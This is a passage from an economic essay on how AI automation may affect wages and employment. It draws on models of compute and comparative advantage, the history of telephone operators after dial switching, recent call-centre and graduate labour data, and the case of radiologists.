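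Smith's answer is that the opportunity cost of AI should rise without limit, because more abundant AI makes society richer and so increases demand for AI. Restrepo's model supports only part of this. Compute never becomes free, but in the smooth transition the value of each unit falls until it settles at A. The total value of compute keeps growing because there is more of it, but that doesn't help a worker who replaces a fixed number of units. The value of each unit grows without limit only if technology also keeps improving.

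Restrepo explains that if computing power keeps growing, people will not keep any bottleneck job to themselves, even one they do relatively best. If computers only delivered meals and people only cooked them, ten cooks would limit the economy to ten meals a day however much compute it had, so it is better for computers to cook too. In trade theory, two countries usually each specialise in what they do relatively best, but when one is much larger, it makes both goods and its costs set their relative price. The small country, which stands for people in an economy with AGI, still specialises and gains from trade at that price.

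Smith stressed when he reposted *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* in 2026 that he had called good jobs possible, not certain. He now wrote that comparative advantage guarantees them if something limits AI that does not limit people. Compute is such a limit, and Smith notes that the cost of a chip factory doubles about every four years. But people also need energy, and the owners of AI could outbid them for it. He therefore favours laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the energy and land that people need. These laws, more than comparative advantage, would then protect people.

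Smith also worries that comparative advantage could shift faster than people can retrain. For example, if medicine went from people to AI and back within ten years, medical schools would have deteriorated in the meantime.

Another problem is that involving people can slow down work that machines do much faster. In *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a reply to Smith, Steve Newman argues that the theory relies on simplifying assumptions that don't hold with strong AI, including that people and machines can divide up work without losing time or effort. A team of AI agents that finishes each step in seconds may have to brief a person, wait an hour for the result and check it for mistakes.

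Restrepo's work equation has no term for the compute used up in working with a person, but one is easy to add. A human cook in the meal economy frees 4 units of compute. If working with the cook uses up 1 unit, the net saving is 3, and the wage falls from 0.8 to 0.6 of a meal. If it uses up 2 units, the wage is 0.4 of a meal, less than the 0.5 a person can make without computers. People would then do better to leave and cook for each other, provided they could get the land. At 4 units or more, nobody in the AGI economy would hire a human cook at any wage.

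### Wages before the last task goes

Restrepo mostly describes where the economy ends up. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh simulate how wages change along the way. In their model, capital takes time to build, and every product requires many small tasks that cannot easily replace one another. At any moment, machines can do a fraction of these tasks, and only people can do the rest.

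Workers can lose their scarcity value well before machines can do everything. This happens when the automated fraction of tasks exceeds capital's share of total capital and labour. With ten times as much capital as labour, the threshold is ten elevenths, or 91% of tasks. Beyond it, there are more workers than the remaining human tasks can use, so some have to do tasks that machines can also do, and everyone's wage falls to what a machine earns its owner. In one example with this ratio, wages rise at an increasing rate until about 80% of tasks are automated, and soon afterwards fall by 85%.

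The simulations differ in how fast automation goes and in whether some tasks always remain for people.

| Scenario | Automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
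| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly and never all | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |
| Business as usual with a fixed input | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25 |

In the bout of automation, wages recover once investment has supplied enough capital for the automated tasks, because the people who do the remaining tasks are then scarce again. The last row adds an input such as minerals, whose owners receive a tenth of income. This is enough to make wages eventually fall in the mildest scenario.

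These collapses are consistent with Restrepo's proof that total wages do not fall, because the simulations start from an economy that is already partly automated. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, the wage under full automation equals the wage with no automation. The simulations start with 61% of tasks automated, to match a modern economy, and their starting values imply a wage of about 1.4. After the collapse the wage is 0.5, which is nearly two-thirds lower than at the start of the simulation but no lower than before there were any machines.

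These averages don't show differences between workers. In a version of Korinek and Suh's model where people differ in skill, a shrinking minority who can still do the hardest tasks may earn more and more, while everyone else's pay falls to the cost of having a machine do the same work. Automating research helps everyone, because better technology raises wages as well as profits.

A government could also protect wages by slowing automation. In the baseline AGI scenario, a planner who wants wages to grow as fast as possible starts to hold automation back in about year 14, and wages then keep growing instead of collapsing. The lost output is small at first but eventually amounts to almost everything the economy could have produced. Society might get a similar effect by reserving enough jobs for humans, such as priest and judge, which Korinek and Suh call "nostalgic jobs".

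### Can a falling labour share raise wages?

Wages can rise while the labour share falls if output grows enough, as the table in the first section showed. Autor and Kausik (2026) ask whether rich countries are in this position in *Resolving the automation paradox*. They prove that, in a competitive economy with constant returns, the labour share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. If the actual share is higher, more automation raises wages.

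They estimate from data on the United States and eleven other industrialised countries that the labour share is too high in all twelve. In the United States, a 1% fall in the labour share, for example from 60% to 59.4%, would raise the average wage by about 2.4%. They attribute 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019 to the falling labour share. In the other countries the share rose slightly between 1995 and 2021, and they estimate that this reduced wage growth by about 6%.

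The estimates are much less secure than the theorem. In the simplest case of the formula behind them, output per hour is proportional to k^(1−λ), where k is capital per hour of work and λ is the labour share. A lower λ makes the exponent larger, which raises output only if k is more than 1. But for $200 of capital per hour, k is 200 when measured in dollars and 0.2 when measured in thousands of dollars. If the technology term is held fixed, the choice of unit can therefore determine whether a lower labour share raises or reduces output in the formula.

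Autor and Kausik add that their result applies when innovation or investment lowers the labour share. If the share falls because firms gain market power, they expect wages to fall too. And if workers own little capital, a higher average wage could come with much greater inequality.

Wages and the labour share can diverge for long periods, but how long depends on how easily machines can replace people. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026) models an economy in which AI raises wages unless it is a far closer substitute for labour than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from economies in which machines still needed workers. In Restrepo's AGI economy, a worker and the right amount of compute are perfect substitutes in every bottleneck job, a case Yango treats as implausible.

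## Telephone operators and call centres: where displaced workers went

In the models in the last section, displaced workers move straight into whatever jobs are left. American telephone operators had to find those jobs themselves, and economists have unusually good evidence of what happened to them. In 1920 most callers told an operator whom they wanted to speak to, and she connected the two lines by plugging a wire into a switchboard. About 2% of working women in the United States were operators, and the job was the fifth most common among those aged 16 to 20. AT&T, which ran most of the network, was the country's largest employer in the early 1920s, and roughly half its staff were operators.

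AT&T turned to machines because its network was growing. Each new subscriber could call all the existing ones, so a big city had billions of possible connections, and operators became increasingly expensive. Automatic switches, which let callers dial numbers themselves, had existed since the 1890s, but at first they cost more than operators and performed worse. AT&T's engineers began to recommend them for large cities in 1917. About a third of the company's telephones had dials by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but AT&T did not finish converting its network until 1978.

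### What happened to the operators

This slow spread gave economists something close to an experiment. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched to dial telephones in December 1924, while Lowell, a similar manufacturing town ten miles away, kept its operators until March 1939. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, collected switch dates from AT&T's archives and more than 26,000 newspaper pages. They focused on about 2,850 cities with no more than 100,000 people, where the whole city usually switched at once. By 1940, 261 of these cities had switched. Comparing them with cities of similar size that had not switched separates the effect of the dial from the effects of national events such as the Depression.

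When a city switched to dial telephones, the number of young operators there immediately fell by 50% to 80%. Feigenbaum and Gross traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next to find out what became of them. Many of the women had married and changed their names, so the researchers used family trees that amateur genealogists had put together online. They compared the operators with working women of similar age and background from the same neighbourhood.

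Ten years later, operators in cities that had switched were 8 percentage points less likely to still have the job than those in cities that had not, so about a third of the women who would have stayed had lost it. Few of them found other work in the telephone industry or at the private switchboards of hotels and large firms. Operators over 25 suffered most and were about 7 points less likely to be working at all.

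Those who did have work were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of operators in cities without dials. This figure uses the typical pay of each occupation, because the census did not ask about income until 1940, so it misses anyone who earned less than usual for her new job. A 1933 report by the Women's Bureau of the US Department of Labor covers 78 operators who lost their jobs in two cities. A year later, 51 of them had work again, but many had been unemployed in between and now earned less.

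The switch to dial telephones made operators about 10 percentage points more likely to move to a lower-paid occupation. That was a serious loss for the women concerned, but it did not affect most operators. Many would have left anyway, since up to 40% of operators quit each year. Imas's claim to Patel that the operators returned to work at lower salaries and were mostly underemployed is therefore too bleak.

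### The women who never became operators

Feigenbaum and Gross also looked at the young women who reached working age after dial telephones arrived. They studied white, American-born women, because AT&T hired hardly anyone else as an operator. These women took other jobs, so their employment rate did not change. Nor did more of them stay at school or marry.

| Occupation | Change in its share of working women aged 16 to 25 |
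|---|---|
| Telephone operator | −1.5 percentage points |
| Waitress | +0.8 |
| Typist or secretary | +0.5 |
| Beautician | +0.1 |

Typists earned about as much as operators, but waitresses earned less, and over half of operators' lost share of employment went to waitressing. The typical pay of the occupations these women worked in fell by about 1% overall, and by about 2% for those under 21.

Most of the additional secretaries worked in industries that had not employed secretaries before. Feigenbaum and Gross think businesses found new work for young women once the telephone company stopped hiring so many of them. But in cities that depended on manufacturing and where the Depression had weakened demand, more jobs seem to have been lost than created.

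Employment can recover after automation even if the displaced workers do not, because the new jobs may go to other people. Suppose dial telephones replace a town's 100 operators, and its shops and offices then create 100 jobs for typists and waitresses. If 18-year-olds take all of these jobs, the number of jobs and the employment rate of young women will show a full recovery, even though a 35-year-old former operator is still looking for work.

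Turnover was so high that a telephone company with 100 operators had to hire about 40 a year. Most of the women who missed out on the job because of automation had therefore not yet started it, and many never noticed the effect. They had no experience or seniority to lose. Operators also became older as a group, because the long-distance and emergency calls that still needed an operator went to experienced staff. In 1920 more than two-thirds of the telephone industry's operators were women aged 16 to 25, but by 1940 only 28% were.

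The evidence that newcomers found other work is also weaker than the evidence that existing operators were harmed. The lost jobs had employed only about 0.7% of all young women in these cities, so their effect is hard to detect among ordinary changes in employment. Feigenbaum and Gross can rule out, with slightly less than 90% confidence, a fall in employment as large as the loss of operator jobs.

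### Call centres in 2026

Call-centre work is the obvious modern counterpart to telephone operating. It also involves handling other people's calls and gives many young people their first office job, especially in poorer countries. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, by the workforce data company Revelio Labs, reports that global call-centre employment in 2026 was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. In the company's quarterly figures, which go back to 2009, employment was lower than a year earlier only in the last eight quarters.

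The decline began in rich countries at about the time AI chatbots spread. A comparison within middle-income countries makes it less likely that this timing is a coincidence. Before ChatGPT came out, call-centre employment there rose and fell with other office work. Since then, other office work has kept growing while call centres have stalled or shrunk.

Most people who leave call centres in these countries don't move to better jobs. Revelio Labs reports that 10.8% of those who find another job go into technical support, software and similar fields, where their median pay rises by 7% to 13%. Half take other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less money. This resembles what happened to the telephone operators, although people also leave call centres for reasons unrelated to AI.

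The Philippines, a major call-centre location, seems to contradict all this. The industry there added about 60,000 workers in 2025 and now employs 1.68 million, according to the economist J.C. Punongbayan in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). These figures come from the industry's own association and include back-office work. They also stop at the end of 2025, whereas the steepest fall in Revelio's data came in the latest quarter.

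But even if call-centre employment is really rising in the Philippines, it could be falling worldwide, because companies in rich countries may be sending more of their remaining calls abroad. AI may be helping them do so. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that better language technology makes it easier to trade labour between countries, much as automatic translation on eBay increased exports by 17.5%. Filipino workers could then gain work that American workers lose, at least until AI can handle the calls itself.

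When calls become cheaper to answer, the number of workers a call centre needs depends on how many more calls people make. One study found that AI help allowed support workers to resolve 15% more problems per hour. With that gain, a company needs 13% fewer workers if customers have the same number of problems as before, and just as many workers if customers have 15% more problems. The Philippine industry is still growing by 3.7% a year, but it has given up its target for 2028, which would have required 9.6%. Punongbayan thinks the target was partly too ambitious.

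So far this is very different from the arrival of the dial, which immediately took most of a city's young operators off the switchboard. A company with high staff turnover can shrink by 5% over almost three years without dismissing anyone, just by hiring fewer people. The people who lose out are those who would have applied.

### Young workers and the American labour market

The United States as a whole shows little sign of mass displacement. The Budget Lab at Yale has tracked AI's effects on employment since 2025. Its first study found that the mix of occupations was changing a little faster than in the past, but that this had begun before AI became common (Datamation, *AI Hasn’t Dented US Jobs, Yale Budget Lab Study Finds*, 2025). Its October 2026 update still found no clear link between AI use and employment (EconoTimes, *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear*,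 2026). American employers added 165,000 jobs that month, and the government revised its August and September figures upwards by 84,000 (PBS News, *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns*, 2026).

If companies are hiring less instead of dismissing people, though, the effect should appear first among young workers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed work, even after accounting for how each firm was doing. Experienced workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. The losses were concentrated where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to augment their own work. According to The Straits Times, a later version of the study found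 that the gap was still there in June 2026, mostly because of weaker hiring. The researchers stress that these findings are early and descriptive, and don't prove that AI is the cause.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found in government survey data that unemployment among recent graduates in the summer of 2026 was not unusually high for the season. It also did not rise significantly compared with unemployment among older graduates or young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but had stopped looking added almost two percentage points to the rate, but this broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either.

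These results conflict less than they appear to. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer works in a shop instead, employment falls in an occupation exposed to AI, but unemployment does not rise. The same would have been true of the young women who became waitresses instead of telephone operators. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) likewise suggests that AI may be slowing hiring without raising unemployment.

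Imas is more sceptical. He told Patel that hiring of junior developers had grown more slowly than before but had not collapsed, and that demand for senior developers had, if anything, increased. He also warned against taking announcements of AI layoffs at face value. If investors expect companies to replace people with AI, a manager may lay off staff just to look up to date, even when this harms the company.

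### Accounting and the labour share

Workers can also lose ground without losing their jobs, if labour's share of income falls. Economists disagree about how much of its long decline is real. Imas told Patel that statisticians have changed the accounting rules several times in the past few decades, and he cited research in which the share does not fall at all if the rules stay constant. One change was to count software and research as investment. Suppose a company sells goods worth 100, pays 60 in wages and keeps 40. Some of its employees write software worth 10 for the company's own use. Under the old rules the software did not count as output, so labour's share was 60%. Under the present rules it does, so output is 110 and labour's share is 54.5%, although nobody's pay has changed.

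If the software were worth 20, the share would be 50%. So the newer measure can fall for years while the older one stays level, as long as companies build up software and research faster than sales. The present rules make sense, since the software belongs to the company's owners and may earn them money for years. But AI companies invest heavily in software and research, so a fall in the measured share during the AI boom would be weak evidence that AI is taking income from workers.

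### The messy middle

Molly Kinder, a co-author of the first Yale study, has described a future she calls the "messy middle". As Imas explained it to Patel, workers slide into lower-paid jobs, as the telephone operators did, rather than becoming unemployed in large numbers. Imas considers this one of the worst possibilities politically. Governments reacted quickly to Covid because it was an emergency. A sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points would also be one, but a slow fall in pay might never prompt a response.

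There is some evidence that this has begun. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study by the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations by how much their workers used Anthropic's Claude. It reports a 6.7% decline in real wage growth after 2023 in the heavily exposed occupations, but no detectable loss of jobs. The lowest-paid quarter lost 10.7%, while top earners had no significant loss. The total cost to 5.8 million workers was about $28 billion a year, or $4,800 each.

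This finding calls for caution because low-paid workers in America had received unusually large raises just after the pandemic, which would probably have tapered off even without AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the reverse pattern, in which young people's employment changed but their pay hardly did. Both findings could be right about different groups, but neither has yet shown that AI is pushing large numbers of people into worse jobs.

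Patel asked his guests about a harsher version of the messy middle, in which AI displaces many people without creating enough wealth to compensate them. Trammell replied that this could happen only in "a pretty narrow window". He argued that technology that can automate enough jobs to cause a new kind of political problem should also make the economy grow very fast, unless it is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces.

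Suppose an employee who costs $100,000 a year loses her job to AI and finds another at $70,000. If the AI costs $95,000, her old employer saves $5,000, and even if the government taxed all of that and gave it to her, she would still be $25,000 worse off. If the AI costs $10,000, the employer saves $90,000, three times what she lost. Patel added that the harsh version also requires AI to replace one profession at a time. He doubts this, because a system able to do everything a software engineer does could probably do an accountant's job as well, and the savings would then be large.

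Dial switching, however, did fall within Trammell's window. Feigenbaum and Gross found that it did little for productivity, so it displaced telephone operators without creating much new wealth. AI will probably be much cheaper than the workers it fully replaces, and Trammell argues persuasively that there will be enough money to compensate them, but they may not receive it. Patel pointed out that a government would not know who had lost a job because of AI. Voters on ordinary pay would also be reluctant to send $200,000 a year to a former Meta engineer. Without those payments, displaced workers can end up in worse jobs even in a very rich economy.

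### When there is no next job

Economists' forecasts of what comes next differ widely, according to a comparison by Andrey Fradkin, Brian Jabarian and Andrew Koh that Imas described to Patel. They recommend combining many forecasts in prediction markets instead of trusting any one economist. Imas agrees, and blames the differences on a lack of data. Nobody properly tracks which jobs are appearing and disappearing, and the main American database of what each job involves is rarely updated.

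In *What Will Everyone Do for a Living?*, the journalist Robert Kuttner (2026) describes asking his phone company about charges abroad. A human agent spent about half an hour on his question without settling it, and then an AI settled it in five minutes. Kuttner, who is among the pessimists about automation, now thinks call centres will disappear within a few years. One phone call proves little, but he also raises the central question by retelling Leontief's story of a fully automated economy, in which the only worker left has the job of turning on the switch. Leontief asked who would get the wealth, and what everyone else would do for a living.

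The operators' history is not enough to answer that second question. Dial equipment could connect calls but could not type letters, wait tables or cut hair, so young women could find other work. Employers created new jobs for them because people could still do many things that machines could not. AGI would be able to do the new jobs too, so businesses would create them for people only if people were cheaper or customers wanted a person.

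Comparing cities shows only how Lawrence fared relative to Lowell, so it would miss anything that lowered employment equally in both. This mattered little when one machine replaced about 2% of young women's jobs, but it would matter a great deal if AI affected most occupations in every city within a few years.

The history is a better guide to the period before that. It suggests that older, experienced workers will lose most, and that young people will find other work as long as other work is growing. The typing jobs that replaced switchboard jobs lasted for decades. Half of the people now leaving call centres in middle-income countries go into customer service, sales and office work, but AI is also becoming able to do much of that work. If the number of those jobs starts to fall too, pay in them should fall as more people compete for them, and young people's employment rate should drop in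 every kind of town.

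## Radiologists: a job that grew after it was forecast to vanish

Radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans, once looked even easier to replace than telephone operators. Scans are digital, and hospitals store huge numbers of old ones that a machine can learn from. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks and later a Nobel laureate, said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would outdo them within five years, or ten at most. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, recalls in *I was there when Geoff Hinton said this in 2016* that nobody on stage objected and that he found the argument compelling.

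Ten years later, the United States has about 10% more radiologists, according to an economist interviewed in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Employers had 7,469 vacancies in May 2026, and 1,470 of them had been open for more than 60 days. Training programmes offered a record 1,208 posts in 2025 (Mousa, *AI isn't replacing radiologists*). Average pay reached $571,000 that year, 9% more than the year before. Mousa, using a slightly lower figure for 2025 pay, puts the rise since 2015 at 48%, though most of that was inflation. Official forecasters expect employment in radiology to grow by 5% between 2024 and 2034, compared with 3% for all occupations (CNN, *This job has become the ultimate case study*).

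This happened even though AI tools for radiology arrived. By the end of March 2026 the US medical device regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had authorised 1,164 of them, about three-quarters of all authorised medical AI devices (RT Medical's *FDA reveals the top 10 radiology AI vendors*). Roughly half of American radiologists use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*.

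Gans separates Hinton's prediction that AI would take over reading images from his advice to stop training radiologists. The prediction was within Hinton's expertise, but the advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who is liable for mistakes. Hinton said in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis.

### Why hospitals still need radiologists

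A study of three hospitals in 2012 found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. They also supervised scans, taught, and discussed results with other doctors and sometimes with patients, who may prefer to hear bad news from a person. If AI had done all the reading instantly, each radiologist could have handled at most 56% more cases, because these other tasks would still have taken the remaining 64% of their time. But a reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans.

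This protection weakens as AI learns the other tasks. Software from Rad AI already writes the conclusions of radiologists' reports, which saves them almost an hour per shift. In November 2026 the FDA gave "breakthrough" status to software that drafts radiology reports, according to the maker's statement, *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). This status speeds up a review but is not an approval.

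Hospitals also found that AI performed worse on their patients than in tests. Accuracy can drop by up to 20 percentage points when a tool is used on scans from a hospital that did not supply its training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding. Most tools look for a single condition in a single type of scan, so a radiologist would need dozens of them to cover an ordinary day's work.

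Developers are making progress on these technical problems. In September 2026 the FDA cleared one of the first chest X-ray tools derived from a foundation model, a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks. The tool looks for several kinds of abnormality at once (Hall 2026, *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod*). But evidence from real patients is still scarce. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that only 0.3% of the cleared radiology tools have a registered prospective trial, one that follows patients forward from the start.

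Faster reading also led to more scans. When Vancouver General Hospital replaced film with digital images, its radiologists' productivity rose within a year by 27% for plain X-rays and 98% for CT scans. Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. In the United States, the number of scans per 1,000 insured patients rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008, as hospitals went digital. Caseloads grew by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, partly because the population is ageing. Better AI could increase demand further by making scans cheaper, but the extra demand helps radiologists only while each scan takes some of their time.

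Finally, American institutions require a doctor. Medicare and Medicaid, the main public health insurers, pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final reading. The FDA demands much stronger evidence for a tool that works without a doctor than for one that assists. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone.

Better AI makes such rules more expensive to keep, but it does not remove them. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York's public hospitals, says those hospitals could replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI now. Gans points out that insurers have reason to be cautious, because one faulty program can harm many patients at once. But a manufacturer can take over the risk. The maker of IDx-DR, which checks eye photographs for diabetic damage without a doctor, compensates clinics for the software's errors if they have followed the instructions.

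### When faster work creates jobs and when it destroys them

Economists often treat a job as a set of tasks. When AI does some of them, workers can spend more time on the rest. As in call centres, whether the occupation then grows or shrinks depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%.

Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and 100 workers each finish one unit per day. AI then does nine of the tasks at almost no cost, so each worker spends the whole day on the tenth and finishes ten units. If competition passes the saving on to customers, the price falls to a tenth, and pay can stay the same because each worker produces ten times as much. If the price elasticity of demand has a constant magnitude e, sales are multiplied by 10^e and the number of workers by 10^(e − 1).

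| Elasticity of demand | Units sold per day | Workers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 316 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 3,162 | 316 |

Employment grows here if the elasticity of demand is above 1. The threshold is higher if AI is not free. When the AI for each unit costs as much as the remaining human work, the price falls only to a fifth of its original level, and the elasticity has to exceed about 1.43. Demand can also reach a limit. A doctor who gets results the same day will order more scans than one who waits half a week, but almost nobody benefits from a CT scan every month.

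Over the past decade the Mayo Clinic in the United States increased its radiology staff by 55%, while the Chinese company iKang cut its radiologists from 400 to 160. Gong, Li and Liu (2026) describe iKang's cuts in *AI Didn’t Replace the Radiologist. It Replaced the Junior One*. The company has more than 150 clinics and reads up to eight million images a year, mostly from annual check-ups that employers pay for. AI now marks suspicious areas in every scan before a radiologist examines it, which has cut reading time by about half. That alone would have reduced the staff to about 200. The company also moved most of the reading to 16 regional centres and paid radiologists bonuses for reading more scans.

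Both of the main American protections were weak at iKang. Faster reading did not lead employers to buy more check-ups, and the radiologists did little besides reading, since another doctor wrote the final report. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, argues that jobs with few tasks are at greatest risk partly because companies have more to gain from automating them. If a company spends $10 million to automate one of its workers' 20 tasks, it still needs the workers, but if it spends the same to automate their last task, it saves their whole salaries. Imas is therefore more worried about the roughly three million Americans who drive trucks than about management consultants, although consultants already use AI for more of their work. One of his readers added that this would make job losses abrupt, because a company has little reason to automate the first tasks until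 it can see how to automate the last.

### One weak step

The ten-task example assumes that a mistake in one task leaves the others intact. But in many jobs a single mistake ruins everything, as when a faulty rubber seal, or O-ring, destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. The economist Michael Kremer named a theory of production after the seal in 1993. In his theory, the value of a product is the quality of all the steps multiplied together. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, applies the theory to AI.

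Suppose a worker spends one hour on each of ten steps, and the quality of a step equals the hours spent on it. Each step then has quality 1, and the product has value 1. If AI does nine steps at quality θ, the worker can spend all ten hours on the last one, and the value of the product becomes 10 × θ^9. This is an improvement whenever θ is above 0.77, so AI can be more than a fifth worse than the worker at every step it takes over and still make the worker more productive. The assumption that quality rises in proportion to time is probably too generous, since a radiologist who spends ten times as long on a scan will not read it ten times as well. But the example shows why partial automation can raise wages even when the AI is mediocre.

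The same multiplication gives companies a reason to replace a person who does the least reliable step when AI could do it better. Suppose AI does nine steps with 99.9% reliability each and a person does the tenth with 95%. About 5.9% of the products fail, mostly because of the person's step. If AI can do that step with 98% reliability, replacing the person cuts failures to 2.9%. A company that makes ten products a day worth $1,000 each would gain almost $300 a day, even if the person worked for free.

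AI may take over a step that a person still does better. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) shows that this can be the cheapest option when the step is part of a longer chain, because letting AI do the whole chain avoids the cost of working with a person. In the meal economy, that cost could also outweigh the value of a cook's help. In the paper's data, AI is indeed more likely to do a step if it also does the neighbouring ones.

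### Simple tasks and expert tasks

It also matters which tasks AI takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two American occupations that computers changed greatly between 1980 and 2018. Accounting clerks lost simple tasks such as basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving. Inventory clerks lost their more expert tasks, such as working out prices, and kept the counting and stocking.

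| Occupation | Workers, 1980 | Workers, 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 | Real hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Autor and Thompson explain this by how many people can do the tasks that remain. When a job loses its simple tasks, fewer people qualify for it, so those who do earn more. When it loses its expert tasks, many more people qualify, and their competition lowers pay. They find the same pattern across 303 occupations, estimating the expertise of each task from how rare and specialised the words in its official description are. They concede that accounting jobs may also have been lost because businesses didn't want much more bookkeeping when it became cheaper. Their model rules this out by assuming an elasticity above 1.

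iKang's radiologists resemble the accounting clerks. AI took over the routine first look, most of those who stayed were experienced, and the company raised their pay. But Gong and colleagues also report that the AI performed about as well as the most senior radiologists. If AI takes over the difficult readings too, Autor and Thompson's theory predicts that less qualified people will move in and pay will fall. A licence prevents this, because a nurse with excellent software still may not sign the report. Licensing can therefore keep radiologists' pay high even after their expertise has lost much of its scarcity.

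It does less for people who want to enter the profession. O'Donnell and Jones (2026), who run training programmes in California, warn in *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* that AI may be taking the routine work on which beginners used to learn. They are writing about the technologists who operate the scanners. The San Francisco Bay Area is about 600 technologists short, so any loss of beginners' work has not yet produced a surplus of staff. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, points out that doctors can safely leave a task to AI only if they understand the task well enough to notice the AI's mistakes. If companies keep only experienced readers, as iKang mostly did, somebody else has to pay for the years juniors need to gain experience.

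### Does human-like AI lower wages?

Stanford's Erik Brynjolfsson thinks developers should aim for AI that complements people. In *The Turing Trap* (2022), he argues that AI designed to imitate people becomes a better substitute for them, so they lose bargaining power and depend on whoever controls the technology. If AI instead did what people cannot do, he says, they could still insist on a share of the gains. He believes engineers, executives and politicians currently have too much incentive to automate.

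*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) objects that the distinction between automation and augmentation is vague and that researchers have hardly tested it. What happened at iKang supports the objection, since the same software augmented 160 radiologists and made 240 others unnecessary.

In *The Turing Valley*, Ide and Talamàs (2026) examine the argument in a model where every problem has two parts. AI is better than people at one part and worse at the other. Because computers are plentiful, AI attempts each problem first, and people help with the ones it can't solve. A person's wage then depends on how often their help leads to a solution.

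For example, suppose AI can handle the first part of 80% of problems and the second part of 30%, while a person can handle 40% and 70%. If difficulty in one part is unrelated to difficulty in the other, AI alone solves 24 problems out of 100. If the two can combine partial answers, they solve 56. The person's help leads to solutions for 32 of the 76 problems that AI could not solve alone.

| AI's ability | AI solves alone | AI asks for help | Person rescues | Success rate of help |
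|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 30% | 24 | 76 | 32 | 42% |
| Strong part improves to 90% | 27 | 73 | 36 | 49% |
| Weak part improves to 50% | 40 | 60 | 16 | 27% |

When a person and an AI can combine partial answers, wages rise as AI gets better at what it already does well and fall as it catches up with people, as Brynjolfsson fears. When one of them has to solve the whole problem alone, progress on AI's weak part also spares people many questions they could not have answered anyway. If AI is far enough ahead on its strong part, this benefit is larger than the loss from AI catching up, and wages rise. If people are also weak enough at one part, wages are highest when AI is as good as possible at everything.

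Ide and Talamàs note that studies of people working with AI usually don't distinguish between these two ways of cooperating, so nobody knows which is more common. Their model also leaves out falling demand, because it has only one product, which the economy can always use more of. The more hopeful result is therefore a reason to doubt that human-like AI must lower wages, but it gives little reason to expect that AI will raise them.

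### Doctor with AI, or AI alone?

Pairing doctors with AI will remain the best arrangement only if doctors keep improving on what AI would do alone, as people did for a time in chess. PRAIM, the largest recent study, covered 463,094 women screened for breast cancer in Germany between 2021 and 2023. Radiologists who used AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 for those who did not, and recalled slightly fewer women for further tests. This is good evidence that AI helps radiologists, although they chose when to use it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. PRAIM also had no group in which AI read the scans alone, so it does not show how much the doctors added.

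Older research shows that people can do worse with software than without it. In a 2004 trial, breast specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers in a set of mammograms, while a similar group without prompts found 68%. The difference was largest where the software had missed the cancer, apparently because doctors took the lack of a prompt as a sign that there was no cancer. Software that misses fewer cancers will mislead doctors less often, but it will also leave fewer missed cancers for doctors to find.

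In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara received European certification for AI that reports clearly normal mammograms without a radiologist seeing them (The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*). The company cites PRAIM as its main evidence, although PRAIM did not test this use. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, and about 97% are normal. If AI cleared 600 of every 1,000 mammograms and two doctors still read each of the others, readings would fall from 2,000 to 800. Doctors and AI would still work together in the programme, but AI would handle most scans alone.

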